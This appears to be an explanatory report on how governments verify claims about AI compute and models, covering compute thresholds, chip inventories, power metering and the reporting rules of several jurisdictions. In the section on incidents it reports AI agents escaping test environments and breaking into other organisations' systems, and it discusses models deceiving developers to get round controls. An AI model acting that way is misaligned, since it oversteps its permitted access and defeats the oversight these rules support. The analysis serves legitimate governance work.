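# What Governments Want Verified About AI Compute and Model Use, and How to Choose What to Check

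## What does it mean to verify a claim about AI?

Verifying artificial intelligence (AI) means checking whether a company or government does what it has said or agreed it would do with its AI systems. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, adds that an ideal scheme would also protect both sides' most important secrets. In terms borrowed from computer security, the prover is the party whose compliance is in question, and the verifier is the party that checks it. The verifier checks a claim, which is a specific statement about chips, a model or its use that evidence could show to be true or false. The claim that a scheme is designed to check is its verification target.

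The approach goes back to an April 2019 workshop and the report that grew out of it, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020). The report defines verifiable claims as falsifiable statements that evidence and arguments can make more or less likely. It focuses mainly on developers who want to back up their own promises on safety, security, fairness and privacy, and it sorts the means of doing so into institutions (such as outside audits), software and hardware.

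### Compute, models and the frontier

Compute means both the specialised chips that run AI and the amount of calculation they perform. Companies install the chips in data centres and wire them into clusters, so that thousands can work on one job. Any job the chips run is called a workload.

Researchers count the compute behind a model in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as a multiplication. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the law blog Inside Privacy's summary of that international review of the evidence.

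A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers to improve the outputs. Inference runs the trained model, without changing its weights, to produce text, code or other output for a user. After training, the weights are a file that people can copy.

Developing a model and using it can leave very different traces. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), creating the largest models took tens of thousands of leading chips and hundreds of millions of dollars at the time, whereas someone with the weights of an openly released model could make small changes to it, or run it a little, for a few thousand dollars. Serving a model to millions of customers is also a large industrial activity, but small-scale use is easy to miss.

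A frontier model is a general-purpose model about as capable as the best in existence at the time, so the threshold rises as models improve. Inspectors cannot determine a model's capability by examining a building or a shipment of chips. Even developers struggle to verify many properties of their own models, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, because the techniques for understanding a model's inner workings are still too weak. The board therefore considers compute one of the most promising things to check. Frontier training requires compute, which takes up space, uses power and comes in countable units, and a single company, TSMC, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Data and algorithms are harder to track because they fit on a disk, as is electricity because it has many other uses.

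### From a policy goal to evidence

A government may want warning of a much more capable model, but inspectors cannot check that policy goal until someone turns it into a rule. A common candidate is that no training run above X FLOP may start without notice. In the version the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes, a developer notifies its host government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and firms that rent out compute confirm the notice before granting access to a large cluster.

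Training compute is a measurable proxy for what the government cares about, so a rule that sets a compute threshold, X, can fail to serve the government's goal even if nobody cheats. A developer with better algorithms might get a far more capable model from a run that stays below X, and a wasteful run above X might produce nothing remarkable. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, acknowledges that even perfect verification of such a technical rule would leave open whether the rule serves its purpose, and it leaves that question to separate work.

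Next, the rule has to become a claim about a particular prover, such as "Between January and June this company started no training run above 10^26 FLOP without first filing a notice." The terms in the claim need precise definitions. For example, developers increasingly use one model to generate training data for another, which is inference. If the claim doesn't specify whether that compute counts towards the training run, the company and the regulator could honestly disagree about whether the company broke the rule.

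Harack and colleagues propose a useful test for the wording of a claim. A claim is verifiable in theory if keeping or breaking it would produce evidence that could reach the verifier. Statements about intent, such as "We are training this model for peaceful purposes," fail this test because a sincere company and an insincere one could leave identical records, though such statements may still be worth having as declarations. Whether anyone can actually obtain the evidence for a claim that passes is a separate question that takes much longer to answer.

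The evidence for the notice claim starts with a count of chips and an estimate of how much computation they can do. Nvidia's H100, the usual yardstick in this literature, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. If a real run achieves 40% of that, 30,000 H100s together perform about 1.2 × 10^19 operations a second and reach 10^26 operations in about 96 days. With only 1,000 H100s, an operator would need about eight years. A trustworthy inventory can therefore show that a small operator has not completed such a run, without anyone checking what its chips were doing. An inventory is not enough to rule out a run by a large operator, because its 30,000 chips might have spent the same three months answering customers' questions or training a model.

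The verifier wants logs from the large operator that record which job ran on which chips and when. The company writes these logs itself and could falsify them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that would make this harder. The device sits on the cables between a data centre and the outside world and computes a hash of the data that passes, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if anyone later alters the data. The verifier receives only the hashes, but it can later pick some and challenge the company to produce the original data inside a secure facility. Rerunning the work there, which is called recomputation, shows whether the recorded inputs lead to the recorded outputs. The verifier considers whether the work was permitted only after this check. The device is meant to stop results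 from leaving the data centre unnoticed, but it would not prevent secret work inside.

Measuring electricity use gives a rougher check from outside. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, put the draw of 10,000 H100s at about 10 megawatts, so the cluster in the example would draw around 30 megawatts throughout the run. A meter would show that the chips were running if their owner claimed they were idle, but it would reveal little about which job they were doing. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) formalizes the problem. The verifier sees only total power, while the prover controls the workload, the number formats, the clock speeds and the idle states of the machines. Even if the meter readings cannot be forged, the analysis has to assume that the declared work ran, because power readings cannot confirm it. Confirming it requires another method, such as recomputation.

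### Four claims that together cover large-scale compute

A company could break the notice claim in several different ways, which Baker and colleagues sort into four categories. Their scheme has become a reference point. Cankaya and colleagues, for instance, use it to state which parts of the problem their device addresses. Under the scheme, organisations that own or use large amounts of AI compute first declare, confidentially, what they have and what they do with it. The verifier then needs assurance of four things.

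| Claim to verify | A breach of the notice rule that would make it false |
|---|---|
| Declared uses are accurate | The company reports a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP; the real run took 2 × 10^26 |
| Declared models and uses have the required properties | The company truthfully reports a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP, never filed a notice, and hopes that nobody compares the records |
| Known clusters are fully accounted for | Chips in a declared data centre run a second training job that appears in no report |
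| No large hidden clusters exist | The run takes place in a facility that the company never declared |

Baker and colleagues adapted this from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors ask whether a state's nuclear declarations are correct and complete. They wanted a list whose items together logically imply compliance. If what the prover declared is accurate and within the rules, and nothing large went undeclared in any cluster, known or hidden, then no large-scale use of compute broke the rules. "Large-scale" means what thousands of high-end chips can do over several months, so the scheme doesn't cover smaller violations.

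In practice the verifier can establish each of the four only with some probability, and the scheme is about as strong as its weakest part. A cheating prover will choose the route with the lowest chance of detection, so excellent logs at known sites add little if a hidden site would go unnoticed. A prover might also split a forbidden run, doing half in unreported hours at a known data centre and half at a hidden one, and stay below the limit in each. To allow for this, Baker and colleagues suggest a margin, such as setting the limit for each part at half the overall limit.

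Other divisions are possible. Koopmanschap and Barten focus on the chips and ask whether monitored ones can escape control, whether all newly made ones come under it, and whether existing ones remain hidden. That suits a treaty that aims to bring all the relevant hardware under supervision. But it groups a false report with an honest report of a forbidden run, and the two require very different evidence. Inspectors would need to rerun the work to catch the false report, but could identify the forbidden run by comparing the honest report with the rule. The four-part version is therefore more helpful for choosing claims.

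### Showing that something happened, and showing that nothing else did

Some rules need only part of the list. If a rule requires a company to run the model it advertises rather than a cheaper one, the verifier only has to confirm that the declared use is accurate. For a cap on how many chips a party may own, the verifier only has to look for undeclared clusters, and doesn't need to check what the chips do. The notice rule requires more checks because the word "no" in it applies to every case.

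A positive claim states that something exists or took place, such as that a model went through a certain test or that certain chips are in a certain hall. One good example establishes it. A negative claim states that there is nothing of a certain kind, such as an unannounced run above 10^26 FLOP. It meets the definition of a claim because a single counterexample refutes it, but pointing to data centres where no such run took place doesn't establish it. The verifier needs a complete account of every place where the run could have happened, and an honest prover has to open up a great deal of legitimate work to show that nothing else is there.

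Where a complete list of records exists, a verifier can check a random sample instead of every record. If a fraction p of the records on the list is false and the verifier checks k of them at random, the chance of catching at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)^k, whatever the total number of records. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks give about a 96% chance of catching one. But sampling cannot detect a cluster that nobody declared, because its records are not on the list.

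Rough global figures show how incomplete the list is. Koopmanschap and Barten, using data from the research organisation Epoch AI, count 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which 15.7 million can be traced to an owning company. They expect that further work could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Most of those chips are probably in ordinary use, but a million is more than thirty times the 30,000 needed in the example above. The count is strong evidence that certain companies own very large quantities of chips, but it isn't enough on its own to rule out a hidden cluster big enough to matter.

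### A regulator and a company, a state and its rival

How good the evidence must be also depends on who is checking whom. Where the law allows, a regulator checking a company can demand records, question staff under penalty for lying, enter the premises and fine the company if it refuses. Courts can enforce these demands, and the company's employees and suppliers are subject to the same law. If a log is missing, the company then has to explain why.

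A state that checks a rival has none of this. It can use satellites and spies, which Harack and colleagues call unilateral methods because they need no help from the other side. These methods can reveal large features such as power plants and construction sites, but mostly not what the chips in a building are computing. To learn that, the verifier depends on cooperative methods, which give it only the access the rival agreed to. The rival will have bargained hard over that access, since whatever demonstrates compliance may also expose military or commercial secrets. Refusing to cooperate has consequences only if the agreement provides for them; Baker and colleagues note that parties could treat non-cooperation as a violation in itself, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation.

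The same evidence can therefore satisfy one verifier and not the other. Confidential computing is a feature of recent AI chips that lets two parties run an agreed program on private data and see only the result. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, considers it probably good enough for commercial models today, but would not rely on it against the United States or China if either tried hard to break it. Stronger hardware for checks between states does not yet exist at scale. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that expert estimates of what it would take range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

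In an agreement between states, a government that polices its companies at home takes the role of prover towards its rival, and it answers for what those companies do. Even if its regulator has examined every log in the country and found nothing wrong, the rival has no particular reason to believe the regulator.

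## What have governments asked to know?

There appears to be no published survey or set of interviews asking officials which claims about AI they would most like to verify. The evidence is therefore indirect, and its strength varies widely. A law that requires companies to report a fact and fines them for lying about it is strong evidence that the legislature wants to know that fact. A speech or a summit statement is weaker evidence, because it is easy to make and usually leaves out the details that a claim would need. Researchers also describe what governments need to verify, as Baker and colleagues do with their four claims. But they describe what a government would need if it signed a certain kind of agreement, which doesn't show that any official has asked for it.

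### From clusters to models

The most direct official request for facts about compute came in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which is no longer in force. It used the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defence, to make companies tell the Commerce Department if they were developing or planning to develop the most powerful general-purpose models. These companies had to describe their training activity and how they protected it, state who held the model weights and how they guarded them, and hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. Anyone who acquired a large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power. The order also told the department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained certain large models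 on their machines.

These reports would have been much like the declarations in Baker and colleagues' scheme, but the order did not set up routine inspections to check whether they were complete. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring companies to report every quarter, but had not made it final when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

Later rules mostly require information about models. The European Union's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model (the company that develops it and puts it on the European market) to keep technical documentation, including how it trained the model and how much compute and energy it used. The provider must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Further duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a legal category for the most capable models that depends partly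 on a compute threshold. Their providers must notify the European Commission, test the models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and secure the models and their hardware. The risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control and cyberattacks, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

Providers have owed most of these duties since August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, whose firm represents such providers. (Some accounts give 29 August, but the press was already reporting the requests on the 26th.)

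### What the Commission asked in August 2026

The requests covered safety and security, as well as copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission wanted to know how companies stop people, or AI itself, from stealing a model. It also wanted to know how much access companies give to outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright because they had not published the summary of their training content or had not answered informal enquiries.

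Some of these answers are much easier to check than others. Anybody can see whether a company has published its training summary, though not whether the summary is complete. If a company says it gave an outside evaluator two weeks with a model before release, the AI Office can ask the evaluator. A claim that nobody has stolen the weights is much harder to check, because it requires showing that something didn't happen. Copying a file leaves the original in place, and a company that missed the theft would sincerely report that there had been none. As Virkkunen put it, the Commission asked how companies reduce the risk. Companies can answer by describing their safeguards, which an expert can judge, but the description doesn't show whether the safeguards have worked.

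Companies have some reason to answer truthfully, because under the Act a provider that ignores a request, or gives a false or incomplete answer, can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The first step is milder. Mätzler notes that the AI Office titled its letters "Simple request for information", and according to Euractiv, a company that doesn't reply gets a second request before it risks a fine for not responding.

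If a provider's answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model, demand corrections and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU, as Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) explains. For an evaluation, it can request the source code or access to the model through its programming interface. The Commission is also building its own secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on providers' statements alone, and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

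The AI Office's powers to enter buildings are narrower. According to Mondaq, it can inspect premises and interview people when it investigates AI systems within its exclusive competence, such as a product built by the same company as the underlying model. Mondaq describes the powers over the model itself in terms of documents, evaluations and corrective measures. An evaluation examines a model the AI Office already knows about, and little on the list is designed to find out whether a company is secretly training a second one.

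The EU's AI Office can get some evidence without going through a provider's management. It has opened a tool for whistleblowers, and companies that build products on someone else's model have a legal right to complain if they think its maker has broken the rules. A complaint proves nothing by itself, but it can help officials decide which document to ask for. This especially helps with secret violations, because a regulator that only sends questionnaires has to guess what to ask.

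### Incidents before release, and the American states

The Commission's requests followed two episodes. In mid-July an autonomous agent running on two OpenAI models left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. At the end of July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations, according to Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). Both episodes happened during tests, so a government that asked only how customers use finished models would not have learned about them.

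California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers this earlier stage. Large frontier developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, and a report with each new frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. This last requirement is unusual for verification because it can cover models that nobody outside the company has seen.

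SB 53 also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The term covers death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or by tampering with or theft of its weights, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. It also covers a model that deceives its own developer to get round controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that breaks into another company's computers without hurting anyone doesn't obviously fit the definition. A developer could legally leave such a break-in out of its reports, and officials reading them might assume that none had happened.

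New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows a similar model. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. The 72 hours begin when the company determines that an incident has occurred. The deadline therefore speeds up reports of incidents the company has recognised, but it doesn't apply to incidents the company fails to notice or classifies as something else.

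Both states can seek penalties for false statements, and California protects employees who report dangers, so neither state relies entirely on developers' goodwill. Having several regulators may also help. If a developer reports an event as serious to the EU but leaves it out of its report to California, comparing the two reports could reveal the omission, although different legal definitions might explain it.

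Illinois SB 315 provides for audits by someone other than the developer. An auditor can compare the developer's internal records with its published promises. This gives good evidence of whether the company followed its own plan, but not of whether the plan was good. An auditor who sees only the records that the company produces also cannot rule out work that left no record.

California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would instead have the state designate private bodies to certify developers or their models. Certified developers would gain some protection in lawsuits over harm. The government would mostly want to know whether the certifiers are competent and independent, and would leave facts about particular models to them. Developers able to choose among certifiers might prefer the least demanding one, so the state would need to watch the certifiers closely.

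### China's tests of what a model will say

China's government asks for different facts, largely for a different purpose. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require a provider to carry out a security assessment if its service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. The provider must also file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

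A technical document from 2024, now a national standard, describes what an assessment involves. The provider assembles a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, among them political content, discrimination and infringement of other people's rights. Human reviewers check the model's answers to at least 1,000 of the questions, and at least 90% of those answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of test questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. The 5% limit prevents a provider from passing the refusal test with a model that refuses everything.

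This is a better verification target than a description of safeguards because somebody else can repeat the test. The provider may do the assessment itself or hire another organisation, and the regulator's provincial offices can ask the model their own questions when they review a filing. The result still depends on which questions the tester chooses, and a model that meets the 90% standard may give an unacceptable answer to one question in ten. The test also reveals very little about how large the training run was or what the company keeps for internal use. A public chatbot could pass easily while a more capable model sat in the same data centre, outside the scope of the filing.

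China's AI Safety Governance Framework, now in version 3.0, gives guidance on risks and safeguards and does not require companies to file anything. It is some evidence of what officials worry about, but a verifier could not report a company's failure to follow its recommendations as a violation.

### The White House Accord

The US federal government has moved towards voluntary arrangements. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine frontier models before public release, apparently because of the models' cybersecurity risks. In September he endorsed what he called corporate "self-policing" (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). On 29 September he and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's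 preferred name for AI).

The companies agreed to four layers of control. They will monitor their models during training and deployment, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and prevent them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways. An internal team will make sure that this monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator will assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Finally, an independent committee of each company's board will receive the reports and make sure that any problems are fixed.

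The third layer could produce useful evidence, but "as intended" lets the company decide what its controls are for. An auditor could find that a weak monitoring system worked as designed. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the Accord doesn't provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Two companies could therefore both pass audits that measured different things. The companies have promised to meet regularly to develop standards, which may reduce this problem.

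The reports go to the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires the company to send them to the government. That makes sense if the purpose is to build trust with customers and the public, as the text says, but it makes the reports a poor source of early warning for officials. None of the layers concerns where chips go or who uses them, so Nvidia's signature also matters less for verification than it appears to.

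Federal policy may still change. The Accord acknowledges that it may make sense to turn its steps into law. An executive order issued the same day called for a federal definition of "super intelligence" within 60 days, and on 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, due to report on risks and opportunities within 120 days. A definition would matter more than the change of name, because it would determine which systems any later duty to report on "super intelligence" covered.

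### Whose word the government relies on

| Source of the demand | Facts demanded | Main purpose | Who checks, and from what |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked in 2025) | Training activity, security of weights, red-team results, location and power of large clusters | National security | Commerce Department, from company reports |
| EU AI Act | Training method and compute, training content, risk evaluations, serious incidents, security | Public safety and copyright | AI Office, from company documents; it can also test models |
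| Commission requests of August 2026 | Protection against theft, access for evaluators, monitoring after release, training content | Compliance with the AI Act | AI Office, from company replies |
| California SB 53 | Safety framework, risks of new models and of internal use, critical incidents | Preventing catastrophe | State agencies, from company reports and whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety plans and incidents | Preventing catastrophe | State office, from company reports |
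| Illinois SB 315 | Results of audits | A view from outside the developer | Auditors |
| California SB 813, as introduced | Whether a developer or model meets a private body's standards | Safety, with some legal protection for the developer | Private certifiers that the state designates |
| China's generative AI rules | The algorithm, training data and the model's answers to test questions | Control of content and security | Internet regulator, from the provider's assessment and its own questions |
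| US order of June 2026 | What a model can do before release | Cybersecurity | Federal government, if the developer volunteers |
| White House Accord | Whether a company's controls work | Public trust | Company team, outside auditor and board committee |

In five of the ten rows, the government starts with the company's own report and learns more only if it investigates or someone else comes forward. These are the revoked order, the AI Act, the Commission's requests, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. China's rules and the Accord also start with the company's own assessment, but each then gives someone else a chance to test it. The total of seven in ten is rough, because it gives a one-page accord the same weight as an EU-wide law, and because two of the other three (SB 813's certification and the June review) are voluntary for the developer.

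Governments have some reason to rely on company reports. At first, only the company has most of these facts, and a signed report gives a prosecutor a definite statement to prove false. Reporting works best where the company knows the truth and an employee, evaluator or customer could expose a lie. The threat of a fine adds much less where the company may not know the truth itself, or where the only contrary evidence would be in a data centre that nobody visits.

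### What Washington and Beijing have asked of each other

Governments can't rely on fines against a rival state, and the United States and China have asked each other for much less than they ask of companies. They held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with an exchange due in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents.

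The two official announcements match closely, apart from the name of the technology. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while China's State Council called them an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The lack of a definition of "incident" is a bigger problem than the difference in names. Washington might think that an AI agent's break-in at a foreign company calls for an alert, while Beijing might reserve the channel for events that threaten its own networks or armed forces. Each could then accuse the other of hiding incidents, even if neither meant to.

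An incident channel lets governments notify each other of incidents but gives them no way to check the reports. If China reports that one of its models has attacked American computers, the United States can look for traces of the attack. If China reports nothing for a year, there may have been no serious incidents, its companies may have failed to notice them, or the government may have kept them quiet. Silence would be evidence of safety only if the two sides had an independent way to find incidents. This may not matter much for a crisis hotline, whose main purpose is to prevent a misunderstanding when something has visibly gone wrong.

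After the summit, Trump ruled out a slowdown, saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He claimed a lead over China of at least a year and added, "I'm not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The second remark bears more directly on verification, since a government that believes it is ahead expects to lose more than it gains by giving its rival access.

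Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a fuller account on 10 November, in remarks prepared for the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), which summarises the Treasury's release, he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology. He also described a direct channel for either country to promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he warned in the same speech that both countries "should harbor no illusions" about their differences.

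Asking about testing practice is a modest request. American officials might learn which dangers Chinese laboratories test for and how, which would help them interpret any test results they received. They would not learn whether a laboratory had run those tests on a particular model, or what the tests found. To make the exchange verifiable, the governments would have to agree on a further claim, such as "Every model above a certain size went through this test before release." Checking that claim would require a list of models and some assurance that the model tested was the one released.

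The exchange could still be worthwhile for that reason. Two governments that have never compared their tests can hardly agree on which result should count as a violation. Describing a method also reveals less than handing over a model or its scores, so rivals can do it even when they trust each other very little.

### Shenzhen: human control, and silence on chips

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent told CNBC afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. The evidence for this specific military commitment is mainly Bessent's description, because the Chinese account was more general. Xi called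 for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relayed a report from the state news agency Xinhua.

There was a precedent in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both understandings concern how armed forces use AI, and neither restricts how capable a country's models may be. They would also be very hard to verify. The logs may look the same whether an officer studied a machine's recommendation or approved it in half a second, and neither army is likely to show its logs to the other. Such a commitment may be useful as a declaration, like the statements of peaceful purpose that Harack and colleagues discuss. It gives officials a standard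 to cite in a crisis, and perhaps some influence over how their own forces design a system.

The United States has meanwhile pursued its concern about chips by itself, relying on its own export controls and on the companies and countries it can pressure. Chips are the subject where it has the most obvious interest in knowing what Chinese companies have and use. Three days before the meeting, it announced licensing rules to stop Chinese companies from reaching advanced American chips through data centres in other countries, and China objected. AI chips did not come up in Trump's opening remarks or in China's official summary of the meeting, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

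It is unclear whether the exchange on AI promised for November took place. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group suggested that the two sides may want to begin with something easier, such as agricultural trade, to show results and build trust. According to the public record up to then, the two governments had agreed to talk about risks and testing and to warn each other about incidents, but neither had accepted a limit on the size of a training run, the capability of a model or the speed of development.

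### A request to control the pace

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 goes considerably further, calling for tools to pace automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building better AI systems. Incident reports would be of little use for this, because the development may already have happened by the time something has visibly gone wrong.

Pace is also awkward to verify because it is a rate, so one count of chips or one test of a model doesn't reveal it. A verifier would have to choose a quantity and measure it repeatedly. That quantity might be the compute a company uses for research, the share of research that AI agents carry out, or the improvement from one model to the next. Research compute is the easiest of these to measure but, like a compute threshold, it would miss any gains from better algorithms, including those that research agents might find.

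Automated research, like model-generated training data, makes it harder to say what counts as training. A rule that counted only the final run would leave out the agents' experiments and code, which are a large part of the activity the letter proposes to pace. California's requirement for summaries of risk from internal use probably comes closest among existing demands, because it covers what models do inside the company that made them, but a summary of risk is still far from a measurement of speed.

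Verification is harder between rivals. A government that slowed its own companies would want to know that the other side had slowed too, including in data centres it didn't know about. It would therefore need to verify all four of Baker and colleagues' claims. Most of the official demands concern only one of the four, whether a declared model has the right properties, such as having been tested or being well protected. The AI Act also requires details of training, which would help a verifier judge whether a declared run was accurately described. Executive Order 14110 required owners to report their large clusters, but an owner who wanted to hide one could have left it out. No demand in the table obliges a company to prove that its known clusters did nothing else, or gives officials a method for finding hidden ones.

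Perhaps governments haven't asked for these facts because they don't much want them. They can punish liars at home, and they haven't agreed to any limit abroad that would need checking. Or perhaps they do want the facts, but nobody can yet supply them at an acceptable cost, and few legislatures will demand a proof that no company can give. The laws and speeches are consistent with either explanation. Interviews with the officials who draft the rules could help to distinguish them. Until then, anyone designing a scheme to find hidden clusters is relying on a judgement about what governments will need later, and can't point to a law or speech in which a government has asked for it.

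## Is a frontier model being trained, and how large is the run?

Governments ask about training because it is the earliest stage at which a new model uses a large amount of hardware. The question covers four separate claims: that a large run is under way, that its total compute is below some limit X, that the developer declared it in advance, and that it uses the declared code and data. One can be true while another is false, for example if a company declares a run on time and then trains on data it didn't declare.

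Confirming that a large training run is under way gives officials early warning. If they learn of a run months before the model's release, they can prepare tests or warn the operators of vulnerable computer systems.

A treaty could use a limit on total compute to hold back AI development, while existing laws mostly use one to decide which developers have extra duties.

Advance declaration gives a government time to act before the model exists. EU law comes close to requiring it, because a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold. In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) expects providers to estimate total training compute before the main run starts, since they have to allocate the chips by then. A company that settles its plans a week before the run starts could still lawfully send its notice a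 week after the start. To show that a notice was late, officials would need to find out when the company knew, and they would learn more about that from budgets and chip reservations than from training logs.

The claim about code and data matters when a rule depends on the kind of model. Executive Order 14110 set its reporting threshold at 10^26 FLOP for most models, but at 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Officials couldn't tell from a chip count which threshold applied. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article that broadly defends thresholds, warns that verifying how much of a model's training data was biological may be technically difficult. The claim also connects the run to the finished model, which matters if officials later want to check that the developer tested the right model.

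### Two ways to estimate the total

Training compute, C, is usually estimated as C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, the model makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models N counts only the parameters used.

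Training takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, so a model with 2 × 10^11 active parameters and 2 × 10^13 training tokens takes about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. That is more than twice the 10^25 threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk, so the developer would have extra duties there. It is less than a quarter of the 10^26 threshold in American rules, so the run would not trigger extra duties in California.

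The other method is the hardware calculation already used for the cluster of 30,000 H100s. In one of the European Commission's examples, a language model trained for 370,000 H100-hours at half of peak speed uses about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At 40% of peak speed, the run of 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP would need nearly 17 million H100-hours.

The two methods draw on different records, so a verifier can compare them. The developer knows the model's size and the amount of data, while a cloud company already counts chip-hours to bill its customers. If a developer declares 9 × 10^24 FLOP and the bill shows 17 million H100-hours, the verifier can ask them to explain the mismatch. *Training compute thresholds*, a study prepared for the EU, discusses both methods and the need for standard ones, which arises partly because compute is hard to estimate for complex model designs.

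Near the EU threshold, even a good-faith estimate can leave it unclear whether a run crossed the line. The Commission accepts a margin of error of 30%, so a provider that reports 9 × 10^24 operations might have used 1.17 × 10^25. Only a report below about 7.7 × 10^24 puts the run clearly under the threshold. The Commission's method also counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, but many chips perform more operations per second at lower precision. A verifier who knows the chip-hours but not the precision could therefore misestimate the total by a factor of two.

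Training compute depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the model, so a smaller model can take more compute than a larger one. One of the Commission's examples has 600 million parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Another has 3.8 billion parameters but was trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens, which took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The Commission uses 10^23 FLOP as a rough indicator that a model is general-purpose, so on compute alone only the smaller model would qualify.

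### Which work counts towards the total

The formula describes a single run, but developers do a lot of computing before and after it. They generate training data with other models, abandon runs that go badly, and fine-tune the resulting model (train it further on a smaller set of data). There is no agreed standard for how much of this counts as "training compute". Many published estimates include only the final pre-training run. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data.

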